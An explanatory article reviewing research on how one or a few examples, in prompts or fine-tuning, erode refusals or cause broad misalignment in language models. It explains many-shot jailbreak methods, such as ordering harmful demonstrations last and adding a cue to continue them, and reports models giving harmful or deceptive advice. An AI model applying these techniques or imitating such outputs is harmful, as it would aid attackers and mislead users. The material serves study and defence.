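# How single examples shift the behaviour of aligned language models

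## What is a single-example shift in behaviour?

A single-example shift is a change in a language model's general behaviour caused by one example or a handful of them. The examples can appear in the prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers, or in further training. Developers train the models they release to be helpful, refuse requests for dangerous material and otherwise behave decently. One or a few contrary examples can sometimes undo part of that training. The number of examples needed, the models affected and the resulting behaviour all vary considerably. Published results are hard to compare, partly because "one example" and "misaligned" can each mean several things.

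### Where a model's dispositions come from

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the training program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the model's prediction error on a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text well but is not yet an assistant.

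Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an aligned one. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes the usual methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In its older form, a separate reward model learns to predict which of two answers people like better, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

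Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of one such pipeline. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion tokens of more selective text. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives about 2.3 million supervised examples and about 200,000 preference pairs. Post-training is still the smaller part of the process. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo spent about 47 days in the pretraining stages and 9 in post-training. The gap was wider for OpenAI's older InstructGPT. By the figures Türkoğlu quotes, its post-training took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, the model underneath it.

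A model's disposition is what it tends to do across many inputs after training, such as refusing harmful requests. Because a disposition describes how often a model behaves in a certain way, a model with a strong disposition to refuse can still occasionally answer a harmful request. Pretraining also shapes dispositions. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites a finding from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that pretraining on documents describing well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems can shift how a model acts even after post-training.

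An example can change a finished model's behaviour in two ways. The first is through the prompt. A demonstration, or shot, is an example of a request and its answer, placed in the prompt for the model to follow. The resulting change is called in-context learning. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and lasts only while the demonstration remains in the prompt. The method became well known with GPT-3, whose accuracy on a trivia test rose from 64.3 per cent without demonstrations to 71.2 per cent with them. Its developers left open whether the demonstrations taught the model a new task or helped it recognise one from its training, and the same uncertainty applies to the harmful cases.

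The second route is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. This changes the weights and so affects every later conversation. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word both for training all the weights and for cheaper methods that train a small add-on. The most common add-on is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by d). The model then computes with W + BA. If d is 4,096 and r is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. QLoRA, a variant that also compresses the original weights, can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model in less than 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, so such fine-tuning does not require a laboratory's budget.

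### Narrow shifts and broad ones

Suppose a museum runs an assistant for visitors, and somebody adds one sample exchange in which a visitor asks the ticket price and the answer is in shillings. If the assistant then quotes prices in shillings but otherwise behaves as before, the shift is narrow. If it also gives the walk from the station in furlongs, suggests arriving by carriage and assumes Victoria is on the throne, the shift is broad. The sample exchange is consistent with both shifts, because it doesn't show whether the answer is in shillings just because the museum's prices are or because the speaker lives in 1870.

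A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, described in *Behavioral Couplings*, produced something very like the broad version. Fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names led it to show nineteenth-century behaviour on topics well beyond birds.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured a milder kind of spreading in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They had a model write 1,320 short texts, many of them odd, and trained language models on one text at a time. After training on a passage that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model began to give vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. They call this priming and measure it by comparing the keyword's probability before and after training, averaged over prompts that share only a theme with the passage, such as colour. Priming was much weaker when the prompts concerned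 countries or jobs, and it mostly appeared when the keyword was surprising in its passage, with a probability below about one in a thousand before training.

Sun's group also put the same texts in the prompt, where the link between surprise and priming was much weaker. So we can't safely predict the effect of training on an example from its effect in a prompt, or the reverse.

A shift can do harm even when every example is appropriate in its own setting. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on such examples, then testing the models in another setting where the same behaviour was wrong. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent on questions of gender equality, and from at most 2.4 per cent to 11.9–31.2 per cent on privacy. The experiments used whole training sets, so they don't show how few examples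 would be enough. They do show that inspecting each example for harmful content is not enough, because a model can carry behaviour that was appropriate in the examples into a setting where it is harmful.

### Three outcomes that need separate names

The least severe harmful outcome is that the model complies with one harmful request it should have refused. A prompt that causes this is called a jailbreak. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, fills a long prompt with demonstrations of compliance. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model refuses as before in a new conversation.

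Researchers usually report such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) break this measurement into a set of harmful requests, a method that alters each one, the system's response, and a judge (a person, another model or a simple text search) that marks the response 1 for success or 0 for failure. The rate is the average of the marks. Each of these parts involves a choice, as does the number of attempts. If a request gets through on 5 per cent of independent attempts, an attacker with fifty attempts will succeed at least once about 92 per cent of the time, so one laboratory could honestly report 5 per cent and another 92 per cent for the same model.

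The judge can matter as much, because an answer can contain no refusal and still be useless to anyone who wants to do harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that asking unchanged requests several times had a success rate of 100 per cent when the check looked only for phrases of refusal. The rate was 50 per cent when a language model graded the content of the answers, and 42 per cent in an informal reading by hand.

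Refusal removal is a larger and more lasting shift. Someone fine-tunes or edits a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests in general, including kinds that were not in the training data. Microsoft reports doing this to 15 models with a single training prompt. Li and colleagues classify it as "safety alignment drift", a term that also covers the opposite fault, in which a model starts refusing harmless requests after fine-tuning.

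Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour on unrelated subjects after exposure to narrow bad examples. The best-known case began with fine-tuning on insecure computer code. The evidence suggests that emergent misalignment differs in kind from refusal removal. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) compared the insecure-code models with models they had fine-tuned not to refuse. The models without refusals complied with harmful requests but showed no comparable misbehaviour elsewhere. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests, yet gave malicious or deceptive answers to innocent questions. A safety test made up only of harmful requests would therefore miss most of the misbehaviour in the insecure-code models, so a low attack success rate is not evidence against emergent misalignment.

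### What "one example" can mean

In the plainest sense, a single example is one distinct item, either a demonstration in a prompt or the only entry in a training set, however many times the model processes it. In a stricter sense, the model processes the item once and the training program updates the weights once in response. In a much looser sense, researchers select one item from a large pool and then train on it repeatedly.

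The vermilion experiment falls somewhere between these. Each update used a batch of eight items, and each text appeared alongside seven ordinary items for 20 to 40 updates in a row. In a separate run, Sun and colleagues presented the text only once every 20 batches, and the characteristic pattern of priming had already appeared after three presentations. That is close to the strict sense, though the effect is a stray word rather than a change of character.

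The clearest case of a shift in the loose sense is harmless. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on one algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. The model's score on MATH500, a standard set of problems, rose from 36.0 to as high as 73.6 per cent, the same as when they trained it on all 1,209 problems in their pool.

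The training was extensive even though the data held only one problem. The researchers first trained the model on the whole pool for 500 steps and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each had fluctuated. They then filled a batch of 128 with copies of the chosen problem and had the model write eight answers to each copy, which makes 1,024 answers per step. By about step 1,400, when the model began to overfit the sail problem, it had written some 1.4 million answers to it. That is the same order of magnitude as the number of supervised examples in the Olmo 3 pipeline.

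The ranking mattered less than one might suspect, since nearly every problem they tried alone improved the score by about 30 per cent or more. The exceptions were problems the model could hardly ever get right. Every run repeated its problem, though. A claim that training on one example changed a model should at least come with the number of times the model saw the example, the number of updates that followed, and the number of candidates the researchers chose from. Prompts are simpler because a single demonstration normally appears only once, but an experimenter may still have tried many before reporting the one that worked.

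### How examples reach a deployed model

Examples most commonly come from developers who build products on top of a model. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says that the model identifies patterns in sample answers and applies them. Some developers write whole sample dialogues, including replies that the model never gave. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that developers can no longer write the beginning of the next reply for models from Claude 4.6 onwards, but can still insert assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

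Conversation history can have a similar effect without anyone planning it, because the model's earlier replies stay in the prompt and can serve as demonstrations for the next one. Many products also save notes from conversations as memory and add them to later prompts, so an example can affect later conversations even though the weights never change. Retrieved documents, which a search system adds to help the model answer, can also have a strong effect. In an early test that Türkoğlu recounts, a model searching a 2016 copy of Wikipedia answered correctly for 70 per cent of the world leaders of 2016 and 4 per cent of those of 2018, and swapping the copy changed its answers with no retraining. Tool outputs, such as a web page the model has opened or the result of a program it has run, add text that neither the developer nor the user wrote. Where a piece of text came from is its provenance,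 and a demonstration of bad behaviour means something different in a developer's instructions than in a stranger's web page.

Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access that let someone change a model's weights. An attacker may secretly add items to somebody else's training data. Hosted fine-tuning services let a customer upload examples and use the resulting model without direct access to its weights. People also share adapters on public sites, and whoever merges one into a model takes on whatever its maker trained into it. The fourth kind is direct access to the weights, which anyone has with an open-weight model because its weights can be downloaded and retrained. (Olmo 3's makers call it fully open because they also released the data and code.) A company that hosts fine-tuning can screen the uploads and test the result, but it can't control what others train a model on once it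 has released the weights.

Nearly all of these channels exist because learning from a few examples is so useful. Anthropic calls examples "one of the most reliable ways to steer" the format and tone of its models' output, but advises developers to vary them so that the model does not pick up "unintended patterns". Training can also work with very few examples. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026), models reached comparable accuracy in mathematics with every size of training set except eight problems, and Wang and colleagues found a single problem sufficient. A model that ignored single examples would avoid this weakness but would be much less useful. A developer who writes one sample dialogue wants the model to generalise beyond the literal words without adopting a new character, and the model can seldom tell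 from the dialogue alone how far to go.

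## How many demonstrations in a prompt does it take to overcome refusals?

The number depends heavily on the model. Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023, answered fewer than one harmful request in a hundred after one demonstration of compliance, and still refused nearly all of them after sixteen. After 128, it answered between 29 and 64 per cent, depending on the subject. GPT-OSS-20B, a later open-weight model from OpenAI, still refused most harmful requests after 128. Tests of newer open-weight models started at four demonstrations, so they don't show whether one would be enough for those models.

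These counts are for plain demonstrations. An attacker who chooses the demonstrations carefully, or combines them with another kind of jailbreak, needs fewer.

### The few-demonstration attacks of 2023

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and Wang (2023) put a few demonstrations of compliance before a harmful request, a method they called the In-Context Attack. They found that this could work even when the demonstrations and the request were on different subjects. They also proposed the reverse, using demonstrations of refusal as a defence.

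Finding a few effective demonstrations can take many trials. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, reached success rates above 80 per cent against small Llama models with short prompts, partly by searching a pool of demonstrations for effective ones. The search tried many more demonstrations than the prompts contained.

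### Hundreds of demonstrations

Until 2023, most models could not have read many demonstrations in one prompt. The context window, which is the longest text a model can take in at once, then grew from around 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million in about a year. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied how an attacker could use the extra room. Their longest prompts used nearly 70,000 tokens for about 200 demonstrations, or roughly 340 tokens each. A 4,000-token window holds only about a dozen demonstrations of that length, fewer than the attack needed, so short windows had unintentionally protected models.

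The researchers had a model without safety training write harmful answers, laid these out as earlier turns of a conversation, and put the real request last. Most experiments used Claude 2.0, but the researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B for comparison. All five models date from 2023 and are several generations behind those of late 2026.

There were three kinds of test. One used harmful requests in four categories, with a classifier to decide whether Claude 2.0 had refused; the classifier agreed with human labels about 98 per cent of the time. Another used yes-or-no questions from personality tests, where the demonstrations gave the answers of a psychopath or a narcissist. The last used harmless questions, about buying a guitar for instance, with insults for answers. Only the harmful requests test refusal. On those, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers at the following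 rates, in per cent:

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Every rate is a multiple of one in 256, so 0.4 per cent is probably a single question. After one demonstration, Claude 2.0 therefore probably answered one question about deception and two about discrimination. The published figures have no row for zero demonstrations, so it may have answered those three questions without the example too. The rates start to rise somewhere between 8 and 32 demonstrations, and they had not clearly levelled off in any category by 205.

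Other behaviour changed after far fewer demonstrations. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations and more than 90 per cent of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the bad answer almost every time after more than about 128 examples. The number of demonstrations needed varies by behaviour, even for one model and one method, because some dispositions are much weaker than others.

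Part of the team repeated the attack with separate code on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. This time GPT-4 graded whether each answer carried out the harmful behaviour or clearly attempted it. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31 per cent of requests. HarmBench's makers had tried other automated attacks on the model, and the best of these had a success rate of 2 per cent. Asking directly never worked.

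The variety of the demonstrations mattered as well as their number. When Anil and colleagues tested requests about deception, the attack failed if all the demonstrations concerned discrimination, but it worked about as well with demonstrations from every subject except deception as with demonstrations of deception. In most other categories, demonstrations from other subjects were less successful, though adding more still helped. An attacker therefore doesn't need examples of what he wants, which matters most for subjects where he couldn't write a correct example himself.

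### The power law

Success rates are a poor instrument when success is rare. A model that answers one harmful request in ten thousand and a model that answers one in a million will both score zero on a test of 256 questions. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how probable a particular harmful answer was under the model, even if the model would hardly ever have produced it. As they added demonstrations, this probability followed a simple curve:

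−E[log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations)] = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, P is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer after reading them, and E is the average over many requests. The negative natural logarithm of P gives a score that is 0 when the harmful answer is certain, about 4.6 when its probability is 1 per cent, and about 9.2 when its probability is 0.01 per cent. A lower score is worse for the developer because it means the harmful answer is more likely.

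C sets how high the score starts, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as demonstrations accumulate. K is the floor below which the score cannot fall. If K were 4.6, no number of demonstrations could bring the typical probability above about 1 per cent. When K is zero, plotting the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of n gives a straight line with slope −α. C fixes the line's height, which the paper calls the intercept.

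With K at zero, the number of demonstrations needed to lower the score to some level L is n = (C/L)^(1/α). If α is 0.5, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many demonstrations. If α is 0.25, the attacker needs sixteen times as many. These values are only illustrative, but they show why a developer would want to reduce α as well as raise C. Raising C increases the number of demonstrations needed, but as α approaches zero, demonstrations stop working however many the prompt contains.

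The simple law cannot predict the effect of the first demonstration, because n^(−α) is infinite when n is zero. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues fit a modified version, C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is a further constant. This curve is nearly flat while n is well below n_c, then falls like a power law. It matched their data better at small counts, though its extra parameter makes a close fit easier. If it is right, one demonstration has little effect on a model with a large n_c but may have a considerable effect on a model with a small one.

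Learning harmless tasks from examples follows the same kind of curve. The researchers gave the base model underneath Claude 2.0 growing numbers of demonstrations from six ordinary question-answering sets, covering logic, trivia and common sense, and the score for correct answers fell as a power law. They take this as some evidence that jailbreaking by demonstration uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If it does, a developer can't easily remove the weakness without also harming the model's ability to learn from examples.

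However, a shared curve is fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because different processes can produce power laws. The paper offers a toy model in which one component of the network averages a summary of each demonstration. The average of n random summaries has a variance proportional to 1/n, so the gap between the chance of success and its limit also shrinks as 1/n. The researchers left it to later work to test whether real models do this. A competing explanation treats each demonstration as evidence about what sort of assistant is speaking, and also predicts improvement with n.

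Larger models were more vulnerable in some of the tests. Within the Claude 2.0 family, they tended to have a larger α and so needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. But on two harmless datasets, TruthfulQA and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, results from an older family of models fitted a law in which the speed of learning did not depend on size. That law did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. Larger models may therefore be more vulnerable only on certain tasks.

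### What training and warnings changed

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, so a harmful answer was less likely at the start and an attacker needed a longer prompt. Neither method reduced the exponent, so once the prompt was long enough, each further demonstration had the same proportional effect as it had before post-training.

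They then trained models against this attack, rewarding harmless answers after up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested them with up to thirty. The intercept rose again and the exponent did not change. The training affected the slope only for harmless answers. After enough supervised fine-tuning, demonstrations of harmless answers no longer made such answers more likely, presumably because the model was already giving them.

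How much a higher intercept helps depends on the context window. If the prompt an attacker needs is longer than the model can read, the attack fails, and the researchers accept that this might be enough for a product with a limited window. But combining the demonstrations with another jailbreak lowered the intercept again, and windows have grown. The researchers concluded that post-training at the time could withstand a few demonstrations but not hundreds. Their claim about unlimited lengths is extrapolated from a curve, because they tested targeted training directly only up to thirty demonstrations. They also left open the possibility that a different kind of training would succeed.

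Changing the prompt worked much better than changing the model. In a test with 256 harmful questions and 205 demonstrations, the attack succeeded 61 per cent of the time without any defence. Putting twenty examples of refusal at the front of the prompt, the defence Wei, Wang and Wang had proposed, lowered the rate only to 54 per cent. Adding a written warning before and after the attacker's text, telling Claude 2.0 that it might be facing a trick and was free to refuse, lowered it to 2 per cent. The warning also worked against shorter attacks.

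This is a very large effect: a few sentences of warning outweighed 205 examples, which suggests that long prompts don't inevitably overpower a model. But the researchers did not measure whether the warning made Claude 2.0 refuse harmless requests or do worse at ordinary work. They also tested it on the standard attack, and an attacker who knew about the warning might have written something different.

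### Mixing harmful and harmless demonstrations

Each demonstration in these attacks shows the assistant complying with a request it should have refused. A model might respond to the compliance or to the harmfulness of the request. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two by mixing harmful demonstrations with harmless ones, in which the assistant helps with an ordinary request.

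Three hypotheses could explain how demonstrations in a prompt overcome refusals. The total-count hypothesis is that a model learns only that the assistant complies, so eight demonstrations have the same effect whether they are harmful or harmless. The harmful-count hypothesis is that only harmful demonstrations matter, because a model that already helps with ordinary requests learns nothing from more examples of doing so. The joint-count hypothesis is that both kinds matter. Harmless demonstrations might strengthen the effect of harmful ones by making the model more cooperative in general (amplification), or weaken it by prompting the model's usual good behaviour (dilution).

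The experiment tested four open-weight models with 4 to 128 demonstrations, of which none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all were harmful. The researchers posed 1,404 harmful requests twice for every combination, with a fresh sample of demonstrations each time. The WildGuard classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The reported compliance rate is the share of answers that were not refusals, so it includes answers that may have been useless to an attacker. Without demonstrations, the compliance rate was already 10.3 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 33.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

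In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful demonstrations even when the total number stayed fixed, which contradicts the total-count hypothesis. The mix made a statistically clear difference with as few as four demonstrations. Length and style don't explain this, because the pattern also held in all three models when Dai and Patel built the harmless demonstrations by rewriting the harmful requests in nearly the same sentence structure.

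To choose between the other two hypotheses they held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. They then fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1)

H is the number of harmful demonstrations and B is the number of harmless ones. The odds are the chance of compliance divided by the chance of refusal. If β₂ is zero, harmless demonstrations don't affect the odds. A negative β₂ means they lower the odds (dilution), and a positive one means they raise them (amplification). Beside β₂, the table gives the factor by which 31 harmless demonstrations multiply the odds, assuming the logarithms are natural. The last column gives the difference between putting the harmful demonstrations last and putting them first, in prompts with 32 of each kind.

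| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Odds multiplied by | Gap from order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 | about 19 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 | 35 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 | about 13 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 | 2 points at most |

In Gemma and Llama, about thirty ordinary exchanges roughly halve the odds of a harmful answer, even though the exchanges have nothing to do with safety. Dai and Patel suggest that the models infer from them that the assistant is helpful and harmless. When 16 of 64 demonstrations were harmful, the dilution reversed the attack on Llama, which complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations. With half of them harmful, it complied 7 points more often, and with three quarters, 17 points more. Gemma's compliance rose by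 34 to 42 points in all three mixtures. For Llama, the effect of a given number of harmful demonstrations therefore depends heavily on what else is in the prompt.

OLMo's result is consistent with the harmful-count hypothesis. GPT-OSS-20B showed slight amplification, which would be hard to detect without the roughly 42,000 data points in the regression. More importantly, its compliance stayed low whatever prompt the researchers used.

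Dai and Patel guess that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B specifically against long runs of harmful demonstrations. If so, its behaviour could still be consistent with the 2024 finding that such training does not change the exponent. Harmful answers could be growing more probable with more demonstrations while the compliance rate stays near its floor, with the effect becoming visible only at several hundred demonstrations. Because the model's weights are public, researchers might be able to settle the question by measuring the probability of harmful answers, as Anil's group did.

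Neither age nor size explains the differences between the four models very well. Gemma 4 (2026) is newer than GPT-OSS-20B (2025) but was far easier to shift. Gemma has about four times as many parameters as Llama, and GPT-OSS-20B falls between them in size.

### Order and training stage

In the three susceptible models, the last demonstrations had the most influence. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came right before the request and lowest when they came at the beginning or in the middle, with little difference between those two positions. Distance from the request seems to matter more than absolute position. With only 16 harmful demonstrations among 64, Gemma complied with 51 per cent of requests when they came last and with 22 to 32 per cent in the other orders.

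Dai and Patel put the harmful demonstrations last in their main experiments, so their headline rates come from an arrangement that favours the attacker. This order also makes the dilution more impressive, because the harmless examples had an effect even though they were further from the request. The recency effect may also help explain the earlier defence results. The twenty refusals that did so little to protect Claude 2.0 came before all the harmful demonstrations, while the warning was repeated after the final request. Nobody has reported testing this by moving the refusals to the end.

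OLMo's developers published its intermediate versions, so Dai and Patel could look for the training stage at which harmless demonstrations stop affecting harmful compliance. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the coefficient β₂ was +0.092, meaning that 31 harmless demonstrations multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. After direct preference optimization, β₂ was −0.011, no longer distinguishable from zero. The final round of reinforcement learning hardly changed the coefficient, but it lowered compliance overall.

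The paper's abstract calls preference optimization the critical stage, but the evidence is a before-and-after comparison in one model, and the stages differ in data as well as method. Elsewhere the paper says more cautiously that the change coincides with preference optimization, which is easier to defend. Harmful demonstrations still worked on the finished model. Preference training seems to have taught OLMo to distinguish the two kinds of example but not to ignore the harmful kind.

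A model can copy the form of a demonstration without copying its compliance. Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the same neutral word and checked whether the models used it too. Llama used the word in 87 per cent of its refusals, so it was learning from the demonstrations even while it declined to follow them. Gemma almost never copied the form when it refused. An examiner who saw Llama imitate the layout of a harmful prompt could easily mistake this for the first sign of a successful jailbreak, but would usually be wrong.

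The effect of demonstrations also depends on the developer's own instructions. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of defensive instruction against six known jailbreaks, with and without a few demonstrations. When the instruction described the model's role as a safe assistant, adding demonstrations raised the rate of safe answers by an average of 2.0 per cent. When it set safe answering as a task, adding them lowered the rate by an average of 6.6 per cent, and by 21.2 per cent in the worst case. A developer can therefore weaken a working prompt by adding sample dialogues, even if they contain nothing harmful. The researchers think that the examples draw attention away from a task instruction but reinforce a role.

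### Frontier models in 2026

None of the models in Dai and Patel's experiment was at the frontier when they published in June 2026, and the evidence for the strongest models is less direct. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits new training techniques with making the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories (extended runs of conversation and action). This improvement is relevant because long runs leave the most room for many-shot attacks, but a comparison with one predecessor doesn't show how many demonstrations it would take to overcome the model's refusals.

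Other kinds of automated attack still succeed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports tests of three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) on 7,826 harmful aims. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. A search that repeatedly adapted its prompts to the model's replies succeeded about 10 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 12 per cent against Fable 5.1.

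The same study also reports figures for "one-shot persuasion", which appears to mean a single attempt to persuade the model, not a single demonstration in the prompt. It succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.7 per cent against Fable 5 and 9.5 per cent against Fable 5.1. Persuasion therefore succeeded more than ten times as often against Fable 5.1 as against its predecessor, Fable 5. A developer who had measured how many demonstrations it took to overcome Fable 5's refusals would have had good reason to repeat the measurement for Fable 5.1.

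## Can a few bad examples in a prompt spoil answers on unrelated subjects?

They can in some models. When a prompt presented eight pieces of reckless financial advice as Gemini 3.1 Pro's own, the model gave misaligned answers to about three in ten test questions, many of them unrelated to money. When the prompt presented the same advice as reference documents, fewer than one in a hundred answers were misaligned. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave no misaligned answers in a smaller test.

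Researchers call this in-context emergent misalignment, because the prompt alone produces the broad misbehaviour known from fine-tuning.

### The same words as answers or as documents

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the effect of reading harmful text from the effect of being prompted to continue it. Each prompt contained eight harmful answers from public collections of risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. In one version, each answer appeared as the assistant's reply to a user's question, and the prompt ended with a new question and a space for the next reply. In the other, the same eight answers appeared word for word as extracts from documents, without the users' questions.

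For each subject, the researchers drew ten non-overlapping sets of eight answers. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 test questions with both versions of every set, which produced 640 answers per version and subject. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count.

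With the financial advice, 30.6 per cent of answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6 per cent after documents, a gap of 30.0 percentage points. With the sports advice, the figures were 32.3 and 0.8 per cent, a gap of 31.6 points when calculated before rounding. All twenty sets produced a gap, but its size depended heavily on which examples were used, ranging from 11 to 44 points.

One test question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, but after the documents it recommended learning a few phrases of the local language and getting to know people.

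Some of the 64 questions were close to the subjects of the examples, such as questions about making money quickly. The researchers repeated the analysis on the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, physical risk, medicine, crime or vulnerable people. The rates hardly changed. They were 28.6 per cent after financial demonstrations and 1.1 per cent after documents, and for sports they were 31.4 and 1.4 per cent. The researchers also tried 35 new questions from another public collection, using four different layouts for the examples. The gap was between 51 and 68 percentage points, but these questions were written to bring out bad traits, so the higher rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

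All these figures depend on the judge. Two people labelled 320 of the answers without knowing which kind of prompt had produced them, and a third settled their six disagreements. By these labels, the judge flagged 85 per cent of the misaligned answers and about 1 per cent of the rest. It missed more misaligned answers in the follow-up experiments. In an audit of 80 of those answers, chosen to include hard cases, a human rater confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged and found 20 more. The follow-up rates are therefore probably too low.

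### What makes the examples a pattern to follow

Because the two prompts differed in several ways, Liu and colleagues changed these features one at a time, using a single set of eight financial answers. When they kept the question-and-answer layout but labelled the examples as mistakes to avoid, the rate of misaligned answers was zero. Labelling them as other people's cases gave a rate of 0.8 per cent. A log of the assistant's earlier answers, with no request to continue it, gave 3.9 per cent, and adding an instruction to go on in the same manner raised that to 52.3 per cent. The same instruction raised the rate for documents from zero to 68.0 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for ordinary demonstrations of the same answers. The layout therefore matters only as a hint about whether to continue in the manner of the examples.

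The instruction alone could still have been making the model reckless. To check, the researchers wrote a safe document for each harmful one, on the same subject and within two words of its length. They then asked the model the strict questions with each kind of document, both with and without the instruction. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of 70 answers that were misaligned.

| Documents | Instruction to continue | Finance | Extreme sports |
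|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Safe | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful | No | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmful | Yes | 54.3 | 54.3 |

If the content and the instruction had separate effects that simply added up, the bottom row would be close to zero. The amount by which it exceeds that sum is the interaction:

(harmful with instruction − harmful without) − (safe with instruction − safe without)

This comes to 54.3 points for finance and 52.9 for sports, nearly the whole effect. Harmful text has almost no effect unless the prompt also contains a cue to continue it, and the cue has no effect when the text is safe.

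In a further experiment, the researchers built real multi-turn conversations and placed the harmful answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in results returned by a tool. Without an instruction to continue, the rate stayed below 5 per cent in every case. With the instruction, Gemini followed both kinds of history. Its rate in finance was 52.4 per cent for assistant turns and 44.8 per cent for tool results, and in sports it was 45.7 per cent for both. Grok 4.1 followed the assistant turns (35.2 per cent in finance, 19.0 in sports) but almost never the tool results (1.0 and 1.9 per cent). Grok's difference between assistant turns and tool results is large, but the questions came from only seven groups, and the difference is not significant at the usual threshold after correction for multiple tests.

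Without an instruction, real earlier turns misled Gemini less than 5 per cent of the time. On the same 35 questions, demonstrations containing the same kind of advice had misled it more than half the time when they were written out inside a single message. Gemini seems to treat a list of examples ending in a blank as a request for more of the same, but an ordinary conversation as something that can change direction at any point.

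### Which models, and how many examples

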